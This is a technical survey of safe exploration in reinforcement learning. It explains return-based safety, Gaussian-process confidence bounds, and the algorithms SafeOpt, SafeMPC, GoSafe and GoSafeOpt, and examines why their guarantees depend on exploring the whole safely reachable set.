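# Formal safety guarantees for exploration and their dependence on exploring the whole safe region

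## Exploring when some mistakes cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. An agent (a program that chooses actions, such as a robot's controller) acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. To find out which actions bring reward, it has to explore, which means trying some actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In safe exploration, the agent must do this without ever violating a safety constraint, although at the start it only partly knows what would violate it. For instance, a drone that tunes its own flight controller has to discover which settings make it fly well without ever testing one that makes it crash.

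Several algorithms provably meet this condition and end up near the best behaviour they could safely have reached. But their proofs bound the learning time by the time needed for full exploration, which means learning the constraint to a fixed accuracy everywhere the agent can safely reach, whether or not the task requires it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) objected in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* that the algorithms of the time actually did explore this way, and used many of their measurements on decisions irrelevant to the task.

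The problem arises in AI safety as well as in robotics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) points out that an agent exploring an Atari game can lose little more than some score, but that in more serious settings engineers probably cannot hard-code a defence against every failure. Interest has grown again with the idea of agents that learn from live experience instead of human-written data. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect this approach to produce superhuman abilities, and both have since started companies. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to pursue superintelligence by reinforcement learning (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*), and Sutton wants to build an AI that learns in real time (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). *Safe Exploration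 via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) shares the vision of learning from experience, but adds that an agent in the physical world cannot risk a catastrophic action even while it is still learning.

### Ergodicity and the way back

Ordinary exploration theory already offers strong guarantees. It usually works with a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. The typical algorithm gives the agent a bonus for going where it has rarely been. R-MAX, a well-known example, treats every poorly known transition as if it carried the largest reward in the MDP, so the agent keeps seeking out such transitions until few remain.

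The usual guarantee of efficient exploration assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. A mistake then only wastes time. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argued that researchers had been treating this assumption as a harmless technicality, when most physical systems violate it and would break before any reasonable amount of exploration had taken place. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot fly back to its pad. Without ergodicity the efficiency guarantee also fails, because a stuck agent learns nothing more. They simulated agents on a grid with heights from 1 to 5, where an agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. Plain R-MAX-style explorers dropped into pits and got stuck, while explorers with a safety constraint uncovered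 more of the map.

Their definition of safety is the ability to return. Suppose the agent leaves a home state s₀ under an outbound policy, and somebody recalls it at a random time T, when it is in state S_T. The outbound policy is safe at level p if there is a return policy such that

Pr[ the return policy leads from S_T back to s₀ ] ≥ p,

where the probability covers both the randomness of the environment and the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. (Moldovan and Abbeel write δ for p. Later papers use δ for the probability of failure.)

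They chose this form after rejecting several simpler ones. A list of forbidden states is not enough, because safety also depends on how often the agent takes a risk. The same action in the same state can belong to one policy that is safe at level 0.8 and to another that is certain to end in a trap. Requiring that some way back exists in every plausible world is not enough either. If the way back runs through one state in half of the worlds and a different state in the other half, an agent that cannot tell the worlds apart does not know which route to take. Averaging the worlds into one model is also a mistake. Suppose a move always works in one world and never works in another, and both worlds are equally likely. In the averaged model, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so an agent that kept trying would be sure to succeed eventually. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of being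 stuck permanently.

Restricting the agent to the policies that pass the test is computationally hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists, for a given home state, recall time and belief about the dynamics, is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof encodes the logic problem 3SAT as an MDP. 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each containing three alternatives. To get home in the MDP, the agent must pass through the clauses one after another. It can choose any of the three alternatives at each clause, but it can move on from an alternative only if that alternative is true. The agent believes all assignments are equally likely, so it has a positive chance of getting home exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. A fast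 general method for deciding whether a safe policy exists would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

Using a stricter constraint than necessary avoids this computational obstacle. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the uncertain dynamics with their average, subtract a penalty wherever the agent is unsure of the transition probabilities, and show that the result never overstates the true chance of return. The agent then only has to solve two standard planning problems, one for the best return policy and one for the best exploration policy that satisfies the constraint. Every policy the constraint allows is safe, but it also rules out some safe policies. In one of the grid worlds, the method overestimated the risk by a factor of two.

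They also tested the method on a simulated Mars rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. Each run lasted 15,000 steps on a 2 km by 1 km stretch of real terrain data. The unconstrained explorer soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the uncertainty of its map by 3,214 units of entropy. The safe explorer reduced it by 7,680 units at safety level 0.98 and 35,975 at level 0.70. These results come from one map, and the advantage depends on the terrain having craters that can trap the rover. The method keeps the agent safe at the chosen level but, as Turchetta and colleagues note, does not guarantee how much it will eventually learn, so the agent may never find a good policy.

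### What becomes of an agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under quite general conditions, no learner can both reach optimal behaviour everywhere and stay intact if ergodicity is not assumed.

The setting is far more general than an MDP. Each outcome may depend on the entire history, the environment never restarts, and the only restriction is that its probabilities can be computed to any desired accuracy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is its expected discounted future reward, rescaled to the same range. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero with probability 1.

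This standard is lenient because it measures both values from the agent's current situation. In a trap, the best possible value is as low as the agent's own. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, gives the extreme example of an agent that destroys itself on the first step, receives zero reward from then on, and still qualifies as asymptotically optimal. Theorists already knew that agents built for sublinear regret, a stricter standard that compares the agent with what was possible from the beginning, fall into traps in environments that have them. Cohen and colleagues showed that the more lenient standard is also dangerous.

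The theorem assumes that, in the true environment, no course of action has a value that approaches 1, which would mean near-maximal reward for ever. This assumption is called No Heaven. Under it, for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation recurs infinitely often from which a fixed plan of k steps would bring the event about with probability at least ε, for some fixed ε greater than zero. Applied to the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or ends up where no such opportunity for its destruction keeps recurring.

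Suppose the agent tries some plan a hundred times and then stops. There is a computable environment that matches the true one so far, but in which the hundred-and-first attempt leads to maximal reward forever. The agent has to be near-optimal in that environment too, and the No Heaven assumption implies that its current expected reward is below the maximum by a definite margin, so it must try the plan again. The same holds after any number of attempts. The agent therefore tries every computable plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring, including the plan that destroys it with probability ε. The chance of surviving n separate attempts at that plan is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 0.00004 when ε = 0.01 and n = 1,000.

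A second theorem covers agents that are optimal only on a long-run average. For these agents, either the event happens or it stops being regularly accessible, meaning accessible in a situation that occurs in a positive fraction of all time steps.

Cohen and colleagues interpret "incapacitated" in the title as describing an agent that can no longer destroy itself, because a person or an autopilot in that condition would have lost most of its powers. They concede that a chess program cannot destroy itself either, yet is not impaired. The theorem is therefore alarming only for agents with real influence over a dangerous environment. It also concerns agents that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. The theorem does not apply to AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments weighted by a prior, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal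 and may stop exploring when it estimates that the risk outweighs the benefit. Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor. Most algorithms with safety proofs instead rule out many environments before the first action, and their proofs compare the agent with the best policy it could safely have reached, which may be much worse than the best policy overall.

### What the agent has to know before it starts

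The safety constraint is q(x) ≥ 0, where x is a decision, such as a controller setting or a state to visit, and q is an unknown function. The agent can measure q(x) only by trying x, and each measurement is noisy.

With no prior knowledge, an agent's first decision may be fatal, and no algorithm can rule this out. For example, there might be two decisions and two possible worlds, with only the first decision safe in the first world and only the second safe in the second. The agent has no data yet, so it must behave identically in both worlds. If it picks the first decision with probability r, it fails with probability 1 − r in the first world and r in the second, and at least one of these probabilities is a half or more. Designers therefore need to give the agent an initial safe set, which contains decisions they know to be safe before learning starts.

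To explore safely, an agent needs more than an initial safe set. The constraint q must also have some regularity, so that measuring it at one decision limits the values it can take at others. Suppose the agent knows one safe decision x₀ and has measured q(x₀) perfectly. If the value of q at x₀ is unrelated to its value anywhere else, the agent can only find out whether another decision is safe by trying it, so an agent that must never fail will repeat x₀ forever.

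*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019) argues that assuming a safe initial policy does not assume the problem away, because that policy only has to be safe. For a car that must lap a track quickly, standing still is enough, and all of its performance must come from learning. Wendl and colleagues (2026) still assume a conservative policy that satisfies the constraint from the outset, known limits on how fast the dynamics, the reward and the cost can change, and a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics.

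### The tools that the proofs share

The simplest form of regularity is a speed limit. A function q is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if, for any two decisions x and x′,

|q(x) − q(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where d is some measure of distance. If L = 2 and the agent knows that q(x) is at least 0.6, then every decision within a distance of 0.3 is safe, since q cannot fall to zero any sooner. SafeOpt, the 2015 algorithm on which much of the later work builds, enlarges its safe set in just this way.

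Speed limits take no account of noise and do not keep track of how much the agent has learned where. For that, most of the proofs use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. Its main ingredient is a kernel k(x, x′), which fixes how strongly the values of the function at x and x′ go together; usually the kernel is close to 1 for near neighbours and falls towards 0 with distance. Given t noisy measurements, the process supplies a best estimate μₜ(x) and a standard deviation σₜ(x) at every point, measured or not:

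μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + s²I)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + s²I)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Here yₜ lists the measured values, kₜ(x) holds the kernel values between x and each measured point, Kₜ holds the kernel values between the measured points, I is the identity matrix, and s² is the variance of the noise. For example, if k(x, x) = 1, s² = 0.25 and the agent takes a single measurement of 1, the estimate at the measured point becomes 0.8 and the deviation drops from 1 to 0.45. At a point whose kernel value with the measured point is 0.5, the estimate is 0.4 and the deviation is 0.89. Far away, neither changes. The deviation σₜ expresses epistemic uncertainty, which more data can remove, while the noise s is aleatoric and remains however many measurements the agent takes.

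A Gaussian process treats the constraint q as a random draw. Many proofs instead treat q as fixed but unknown, and assume a bound B on its RKHS norm to limit how sharply it can vary. The RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is the family of functions built by adding up weighted copies of the kernel centred on various points. The norm ‖q‖ measures how much weight is needed to build q, and sharp changes need a lot. Suppose q must be +1 at one point and −1 at another. If the kernel between them is 0.1, so that they are nearly unrelated, a norm of 1.5 is enough. If it is 0.9, so that they are close neighbours, the norm must be at least about 4.5. Turchetta and colleagues point out that the bound also gives a Lipschitz constant, L = B, if one measures distance using the kernel itself, as d(x, x′) = √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

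Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, note that a function drawn from a Gaussian process almost surely has infinite norm under the process's kernel. Theorems for functions with finite norm therefore do not cover functions drawn from the process, or vice versa.

Under either assumption one can prove the statement on which the safety of all these algorithms rests. With probability at least 1 − δ,

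|q(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜ σₜ(x) for all decisions x and all times t at once.

The "at once" is what matters. An agent takes thousands of decisions, and a 95% guarantee for each one separately would let it fail dozens of times. Srinivas and colleagues handle a finite set of N decisions by adding up the chances of error over every decision and every round, and they allow less for each successive round so that the sum stays below δ. The price is a wider interval. For one point at one time, 95% confidence takes β = 1.96. For 1,000 points, δ = 0.05 and the tenth round, their formula β² = 2 log(N t² π² / 6δ) gives β = 5.5. For a fixed function with norm at most B, Berkenkamp uses a later result, β = B + 4s√(I + 1 + log(1/δ)), where I is the information gathered so far. (Some papers write √β for the same multiplier.)

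If the lower end of a decision's interval, μ − βσ, is at least zero, the decision is safe under every function consistent with the data. It then belongs to the pessimistic safe set, and the agent may act only from this set. If the upper end is below zero, the agent can rule the decision out. The remaining decisions are undecided, and the larger optimistic safe set includes them. If the intervals contain the true values, an agent that keeps to the pessimistic set makes no unsafe choice throughout the run, however much or little it explores.

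Learning time is where the last tool comes in. Information gain measures how much a set A of measurements reveals about the function, and for a Gaussian process it depends only on where the agent measures and not on what it sees:

I(A) = ½ log |I + s⁻² K_A|,

with K_A the matrix of kernel values among the measured points, I (inside the bars) the identity matrix again, and the bars standing for the determinant. With s² = 0.25 as before, a first measurement yields 0.80 units. A second one yields another 0.80 if it concerns an unrelated point, 0.44 if its kernel value with the first is 0.9, and 0.29 if it merely repeats the first. The information capacity γₙ is the most that any n measurements could yield, wherever in the domain one placed them.

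For unrelated points, γₙ grows in proportion to n, because each new point adds as much information as the last. It grows more slowly when the function is smooth. Srinivas and colleagues prove that γₙ grows like d log n for linear functions of d variables and like (log n)^(d+1) for the squared exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions. For the rougher Matérn kernels, their bound is n raised to a power below 1, but that power can be close to 1. With the common smoothness setting ν = 2.5, it is 0.29 in one dimension and 0.96 in ten. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) stresses the importance of such bounds, since a guarantee stated in terms of γₙ is incomplete without one.

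Sublinear growth is useful because it limits how many times the agent can measure points with a large deviation. The total gain is also a sum over the measurements, ½ Σ log(1 + s⁻² σ²), where σ is the deviation at each point just before the agent measured it. Suppose s = 0.5 and the agent only measures where σ is at least 0.1. Each measurement then adds at least 0.0196 units. If the capacity were 5 log n, the total would exceed it after about 1,930 measurements, which is impossible. By then at the latest, none of the points the agent was choosing from can have a deviation of 0.1 or more.

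The capacity γ depends on the whole domain and not on any task, but an algorithm whose bound contains γ does not necessarily explore everything. Srinivas and colleagues compare two rules. The first always measures the most uncertain point, which teaches the agent about the entire function but, in their view, can waste effort if the goal is only to find the maximum. The second, GP-UCB, measures the point where the upper end of the interval is highest and soon neglects regions that cannot contain the maximum. Its total shortfall over T rounds, the cumulative regret, is still at most a constant times β√(TγT). GP-UCB can be this selective because it is free to measure any point. Under a safety constraint, the point an agent would choose may lie outside the pessimistic safe set. To certify that point, as Berkenkamp observes, the agent will typically have to learn about other behaviour that it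 already knows to be suboptimal.

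## What a guarantee can promise, and two meanings of "global"

A safety proof can promise several different things, and an algorithm may deliver one of them without the others. The most basic promise is that the agent never violates the constraint while it learns. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, call a system δ-safe if

Pr[ at every time t, the state and the control input stay within their limits ] ≥ 1 − δ.

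This probability covers the whole run, however long it lasts. Many control methods give the weaker guarantee that the chance of a violation is at most δ at each individual time step. Over a long run, these small chances can add up to a near-certain violation.

Both conditions limit what may happen at each moment. A constrained MDP instead gives the agent a cost signal as well as a reward, and requires its expected total cost to stay within a budget. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, object that such a budget still allows arbitrarily large and frequent violations, because it restricts only the average. With a budget of 1, for example, an agent may crash in one run out of a hundred if a crash costs 100, or commit a small violation costing 1 in every run. A designer can make the budget strict.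 If every violation costs at least 1 and the budget is 0.01, the chance of any violation in a run is at most 1%. SOOPER, the algorithm Wendl and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses a budget on expected cost.

The other promises concern what the agent learns. They refer to the safely reachable set, which contains everything the agent could certify as safe by starting from its initial safe set and taking only certified steps.

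- Completeness: the agent eventually certifies the whole safely reachable set, up to a tolerance ε in its knowledge of the constraint.
- Bounded learning time: there is a number of measurements, which one can work out in advance, after which some other promise holds.
- Small simple regret: the policy the agent ends up with is within ε of the best policy in the safely reachable set.
- Small cumulative regret: the total shortfall, added up over every policy the agent tried along the way, grows more slowly than the number of trials.

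Berkenkamp proves completeness and a bounded learning time for an agent that learns to stabilise a machine. The proof compares the agent with an oracle that starts from the same initial safe set but already knows the dynamics to within ε wherever it has certified safety. After a finite number of measurements, the agent has certified at least as much as the oracle could. The number of measurements grows with the number of state-action pairs in the largest set certifiable from the same start. The proof assumes that the agent can travel to any state in its safe region to take a measurement there, which is often untrue of a real machine.

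Completeness leads to small simple regret if the agent has also learned the reward, because it can then pick a policy close to the best. But small simple regret does not require completeness. A robot that carries parcels along a corridor and has certified the shortest route gains nothing from finding out whether it can also manage the basement stairs. It can skip the stairs if it has some way of knowing that no better route uses them.

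An agent can also have low simple regret but high cumulative regret. Suppose it spends 1,000 trials on policies that each fall short by 1, then settles on one that falls short by 0.01. Its simple regret is 0.01, but its cumulative regret is 1,000. If an agent's cumulative regret grows like √N over N trials, its average shortfall shrinks like 1/√N, so at least one of the policies it tried must be good.

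### Safety without learning

Keeping the agent safe is easy if nothing else matters. Koller and colleagues assume that the designer supplies a backup policy, a controller that is known to be safe but usually performs poorly, and a region of states in which it works. For a self-driving car, the backup policy might hold the car near the centre of its lane at low speed. Koller and colleagues note that this controller meets the safety condition "trivially and conservatively". An agent that always follows it will never violate the constraint, but it won't learn to drive better.

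Their own method, SafeMPC, lets the agent leave the safe region as long as it can get back. It belongs to a family called model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again from wherever the system has ended up. The dynamics have the form

xₜ₊₁ = h(xₜ, uₜ) + g(xₜ, uₜ),

where x is the state, u is the control input, h is a known but inaccurate physical model, and g is its unknown error. A Gaussian process supplies a confidence interval for g.

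Before acting, the agent looks for a plan of T inputs that ends back in the safe region. It cannot predict a single path because it does not know g exactly, so it computes regions R₁, …, R_T. Each region contains every state the system could be in at that step under any g within the confidence intervals. The agent accepts the plan only if all the regions lie within the state limits, all the inputs lie within the input limits, and the last region, R_T, lies inside the safe region.

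The regions grow as the plan gets longer. Suppose the state is a single number, h carries any deviation forward unchanged, the confidence interval for g is ±0.1 at the centre of each region, and g changes by at most 0.5 per unit of state. After one step the state is uncertain by ±0.1. Each further step multiplies the uncertainty by 1.5 and adds 0.1, so it grows to ±0.25, ±0.48, ±0.81 and ±1.32 over the next four steps. If the safe region extends 1 unit either side of the point where the plan ends, the plan can have at most four steps. If more data halves the confidence interval, the uncertainty after five steps falls to ±0.66, and a five-step plan also fits. To slow this growth, Koller and colleagues build feedback into the plan, so that later inputs push the state back towards the middle of its region.

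The agent may find a valid plan at one step and none at the next, because a new measurement can shift the confidence intervals. When it finds none, it follows the rest of its previous plan, which still leads to the safe region, and switches to the backup policy when it arrives. The safety proof uses this rule in an induction over time steps. The agent starts in the safe region, where the backup policy keeps it safe, and at every later step it has either a new plan that leads back or an unfinished old one.

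The theorem holds whatever objective the agent pursues. It would hold even if the agent never found a valid plan and always followed the backup policy.

Koller and colleagues tested how much such an agent learns on a simulated pendulum that has to stay upright, with a motor too weak to bring it back upright once it tilts past a certain angle. The known model ignored friction and understated the pendulum's mass. The agent started with 25 measurements from the safe region. It then repeatedly considered the pairs of state and input from which it had a plan to return, and measured the pair it was most uncertain about. It could restart from any state it chose.

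With a planning horizon of one step, the information gain soon levelled off because the agent could only just step outside the safe region. Of the horizons from 1 to 5, 4 gave the best result. At 5, the predicted region at the end of the plan was so large that it limited exploration early on, while the model was still poor. Berkenkamp expects that the longest horizon would eventually perform best if the run continued beyond 300 iterations, and suggests starting with short plans and lengthening them as the model improves. When the agent had to operate for 200 steps without restarting, 4 was again the best horizon and 5 was slightly worse. All these runs fixed the multiplier β at 2 instead of using the theorem's more cautious value, so the formal guarantee does not strictly cover them.

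The 2019 paper adds a task in which a cart has to carry an upright pole along a rail and stop just short of the end. Koller and colleagues compared SafeMPC with a controller that limits the risk at each step but does not plan a way back to safety. They varied how far ahead the controllers planned for performance and gave SafeMPC a separate two-step plan for returning to safety.

| Steps planned for performance | Failed runs without a return plan | Failed runs with SafeMPC | Final cost without a return plan | Final cost with SafeMPC |
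|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

Lower costs are better, and the averages exclude failed runs. SafeMPC never failed at either 5 or 15 steps. It performed almost as well as the method it was compared with at 15 steps, but did the task very badly at 5.

SafeMPC considers both safety and performance when it chooses an action. In a simpler design, a planner that ignores the safety constraint proposes an action, and a safety filter replaces it with the nearest safe one. Koller and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. An agent starts at 0 on a number line and can step left, step right or stay put. Negative numbers are forbidden, but −1 carries the largest reward, and +1 carries a smaller one. The planner always proposes a step left, and the filter always replaces it with staying put, the nearest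 safe action. The agent therefore stays at 0 and never collects the reward it could safely reach at +1.

Planning for both goals together solves that problem, but it does not ensure that the agent learns enough. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that always follows the best policy under its current estimates may never gather information that is crucial to the task. They recommend adding an exploration bonus to the objective, and any of the usual bonuses can be used. The safety proof still holds, but no theorem in either paper bounds how long the agent takes to find a good policy, or shows that it finds one at all.

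### Covering one region and finding others

Researchers call exploration "global" in two senses. In the first, the agent explores everything it can safely reach, rather than staying local to a task. In the second, the agent can discover safe regions cut off from the one where it started, while a "local" agent is confined to its starting region. SafeOpt explores its whole safely reachable set but can never leave its starting region, so it is global in the first sense and local in the second.

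SafeOpt cannot leave the region it starts in if it certifies decisions using only a speed limit L on the constraint q. Suppose x is a safe decision in the starting region and z is a safe decision in a separate region. Some decision y on the straight line between them is unsafe, with q(y) < 0. The speed limit then implies that q(x) is less than L times the distance from x to y, which is less than L times the distance from x to z. Even an exact measurement of q(x) therefore cannot certify z. The same is true of every other decision in the starting region.

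Gaussian processes have a similar limit. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) proves that, with the usual kernels, the distance between a decision and the data limits the confidence that the decision is safe. In a one-dimensional example with ten measurements, the agent can never certify a point as safe if it is more than about 0.56 from the nearest measurement, and a second safe region lies more than 0.7 away. The paper proposes adding data from a related system, such as a simulator or an earlier prototype, which can show where other safe regions are likely to be. This helps only if such data exist and resemble the new system closely enough.

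*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) can reach separate safe regions without outside data. SafeOpt treats each trial of a policy as a single evaluation that either violates the constraint or does not. On a robot, however, a trial takes time, and a controller can intervene before the constraint is violated. GoSafe uses this to try policies that have not been certified as safe.

GoSafe first runs SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting state. It then varies both the starting state and the policy to build a map of states that each have a known safe backup policy. It tries an uncertified policy only after building this map, starting from a state on it. If the robot reaches the edge of the map, GoSafe switches to the backup policy for that state and records the trial as interrupted. If the trial ends without an interruption, the new policy is safe, and GoSafe explores the region around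 it in the same way. An interrupted policy may have been safe, so GoSafe makes it available again if the map later grows past the point where the switch happened.

Baumann and colleagues used GoSafe to tune two controller settings on a real Furuta pendulum, which balances a pole on the end of a rotating arm. After 20 trials of SafeOpt and 100 trials spent mapping backup states, GoSafe began to try uncertified settings. It had to interrupt most of these trials, but it found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. A standard method that tolerates failures found a similar controller after only 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and 18 trials with 7 failures in another.

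The map has to cover combinations of states and policies, which becomes impractical when the state has more than about three dimensions. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by reusing the safe trials. If a policy is safe from the starting state, it is also safe from every state the robot then passes through, since what happens next depends only on the current state. Every state visited in a safe trial can therefore serve as a backup state, without further trials.

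During a risky trial, GoSafeOpt checks each new state x against these stored states. It lets the trial continue only if, for some stored state x_s with backup policy a_s,

l(a_s) ≥ Lₓ (‖x − x_s‖ + Ξ),

where l(a_s) is the certified safety margin of the backup policy, Lₓ limits how fast safety can change with the state, and Ξ is the furthest the robot can move before the next measurement. For example, if the margin is 0.5, Lₓ = 2 and Ξ = 0.05, the robot has to stay within 0.2 of the stored state.

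In 20 simulated runs with a robot arm, SafeOpt barely improved on its initial policy, while GoSafeOpt found the separate safe region and came within 0.007 of the best value from an exhaustive grid search. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. Sukhija and colleagues attribute the unsafe trials to the stage of GoSafeOpt that works like SafeOpt, and expect SafeOpt would have had similar failures if it had started in the other region.

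Both methods need more than SafeOpt does. Someone has to monitor the robot's state throughout each trial and be able to intervene in time, and the designer has to know how far the robot can move between measurements. GoSafe also requires starting the robot from many different states. The constraint must apply at each moment rather than to a total over the trial, because two stretches of a trial could each stay within a limit on the total and still exceed it together, and switching to a backup policy does not undo what has already accumulated. Neither method is certain to find the best safe policy overall. GoSafe's guarantee requires that the best policy, when run from the normal starting state, never touches the edge of the largest map the algorithm could build. A policy that briefly passes through unmapped states before settling down will always trigger an interruption. Under the corresponding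 theorem, GoSafeOpt gets within ε of the best policy after some finite number of trials, provided that policy is discoverable, but the theorem gives no formula for the number.

These methods also do not reduce the need for full exploration. In its basic form, GoSafeOpt looks for a new region only after the safe set has stopped growing and its uncertainty is within ε for every decision that might enlarge the set or be the best. It then does the same in each new region. Sukhija and colleagues suggest moving on earlier to save trials, but with a fixed number of trials, the algorithm can then lose its guarantee of finding the best policy.

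The dispute over full exploration concerns only the safely reachable set, so missing a separate region does not count as a shortfall. In 2019, Berkenkamp considered an agent that chooses policies for its task while a safety filter overrules the unsafe ones. Bounding the agent's learning time requires bounding how often the filter intervenes, which Berkenkamp judged generally possible only if the agent eventually reduced its uncertainty about the whole state space. The claim to test is therefore that if an algorithm never violates the constraint, any proven bound on the time it needs to come within ε of the best safely reachable policy must allow for full exploration. A counterexample would need a bound that depends on what the task requires and stays the same when the safely reachable set grows in ways that do not matter to the task. An algorithm that explores little in practice would not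 be enough if its proof still allowed for exploring everything.

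## How full exploration of the safe set is proved

Nearly all proofs of full exploration follow an argument that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues devised for SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). They treated safety as a minimum level of performance, so one function served as both reward and constraint. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) uses separate functions for reward and safety, because an aggressive robot controller can track its target closely and still be dangerous. It also extends the proof to any number of constraints.

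### One round of SafeOpt

Suppose there is one constraint q and a separate reward f. SafeOpt chooses from a finite list of decisions and uses Gaussian processes to compute an interval for q and an interval for f at each decision. It keeps only the overlap between each new interval and the previous one, so the intervals never widen. Let l(x) and u(x) be the lower and upper ends of the interval for q at decision x.

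Each round begins by enlarging the safe set. A decision x′ joins if some decision x already in the set satisfies

l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0,

where L is the speed limit on q. SafeOpt then looks for safe decisions that are worth measuring, of two kinds:

- Expanders are safe decisions whose measurement could certify a further decision as safe. Formally, x is an expander if u(x) − L · d(x, x′) > 0 for some x′ outside the set.
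- Possible maximisers are safe decisions that could still turn out to be the best. The upper end of their interval for f is at least as high as the best lower end anywhere in the safe set.

SafeOpt measures whichever of these candidates has the widest interval for q or f, then updates its Gaussian processes and starts the next round.

For example, let the decisions be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, let L = 1, and let the safe set so far contain 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose the agent knows that q is at least 0.15 at 0.2. It can then add 0.3 to the safe set, since 0.15 − 0.1 is positive, but not 0.4, since 0.15 − 0.2 is negative.

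| Decision | Interval for q | Interval for f | Expander? | Possible maximiser? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.50 to 0.60 | no | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.45 | no | no |
| 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.55 | yes | yes |
| 0.3 | −0.10 to 0.55 | 0.10 to 0.65 | yes | yes |

The agent may try 0.3, even though the interval for q there extends below zero, because the measurements at 0.2 and the speed limit together rule out a negative value. SafeOpt measures 0.3 next because its interval for q is the widest among the candidates. If the result raises the lower end of that interval to 0.22, the next round will certify both 0.4 and 0.5. Decision 0.1 is not a candidate because it is too far from the edge to certify anything new, and its reward is at most 0.45, while decision 0 is sure to give at least 0.50.

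SafeOpt therefore does not measure everything in its safe set. But the definition of an expander does not depend on the reward, so SafeOpt would keep certifying decisions above 0.5 as safe even if they were all already known to perform badly. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) attributes this to SafeOpt's separate handling of expanders and maximisers, which makes it enlarge the safe set in all directions, including those known to be suboptimal.

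A successor, StageOpt, separates the two jobs in time as well, with one stage for expanding the safe region and another for optimising within it (*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, 2021).

### From limited information to a complete safe set

The proof needs a precise definition of the safely reachable set. For any set S of safe decisions, let R_ε(S) contain S and every decision x′ for which some x in S satisfies

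q(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0.

These are the decisions an agent could certify if it knew q to within ε throughout S. Repeating the operation from the initial safe set S₀ until it adds no new decisions gives R̄_ε, the safely reachable set at tolerance ε. This set can leave out safe decisions. In the example, a decision can certify a neighbour 0.1 away only if q is at least 0.1 + ε, so a stretch where q is 0.05 throughout prevents the agent from certifying anything beyond it. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) does not use the speed limit and defines the reachable set through the Gaussian process alone, as the decisions that every well-behaved process could safely reach from the starting point.

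The proof assumes that all the intervals contain the true values, which holds throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. Safety then follows by induction. If x is safe and x′ joins the set because of x, then

q(x′) ≥ q(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0,

so x′ is safe too.

The choice of measurements matters only for the next step, which shows that uncertainty must fall if the safe set stops growing. While the set stays the same, no decision can become a new candidate, because the upper ends of the intervals only fall and the best lower end for f only rises. The widest interval among the candidates therefore never grows. An interval has width w = 2βσ, where σ is the deviation just before the measurement. If σ is at most 1, then σ² is at most log(1 + s⁻²σ²) / log(1 + s⁻²), where s is the standard deviation of the noise. The total information ½ Σ log(1 + s⁻²σ²) cannot exceed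 the capacity γ, so

Σ w² ≤ 4β² Σ σ² ≤ Cβ²γ, with C = 8 / log(1 + s⁻²).

The last of N widths is the smallest, so its square is at most Cβ²γ/N. After Cβ²γ/ε² measurements in which the safe set does not grow, no candidate has a confidence interval wider than ε.

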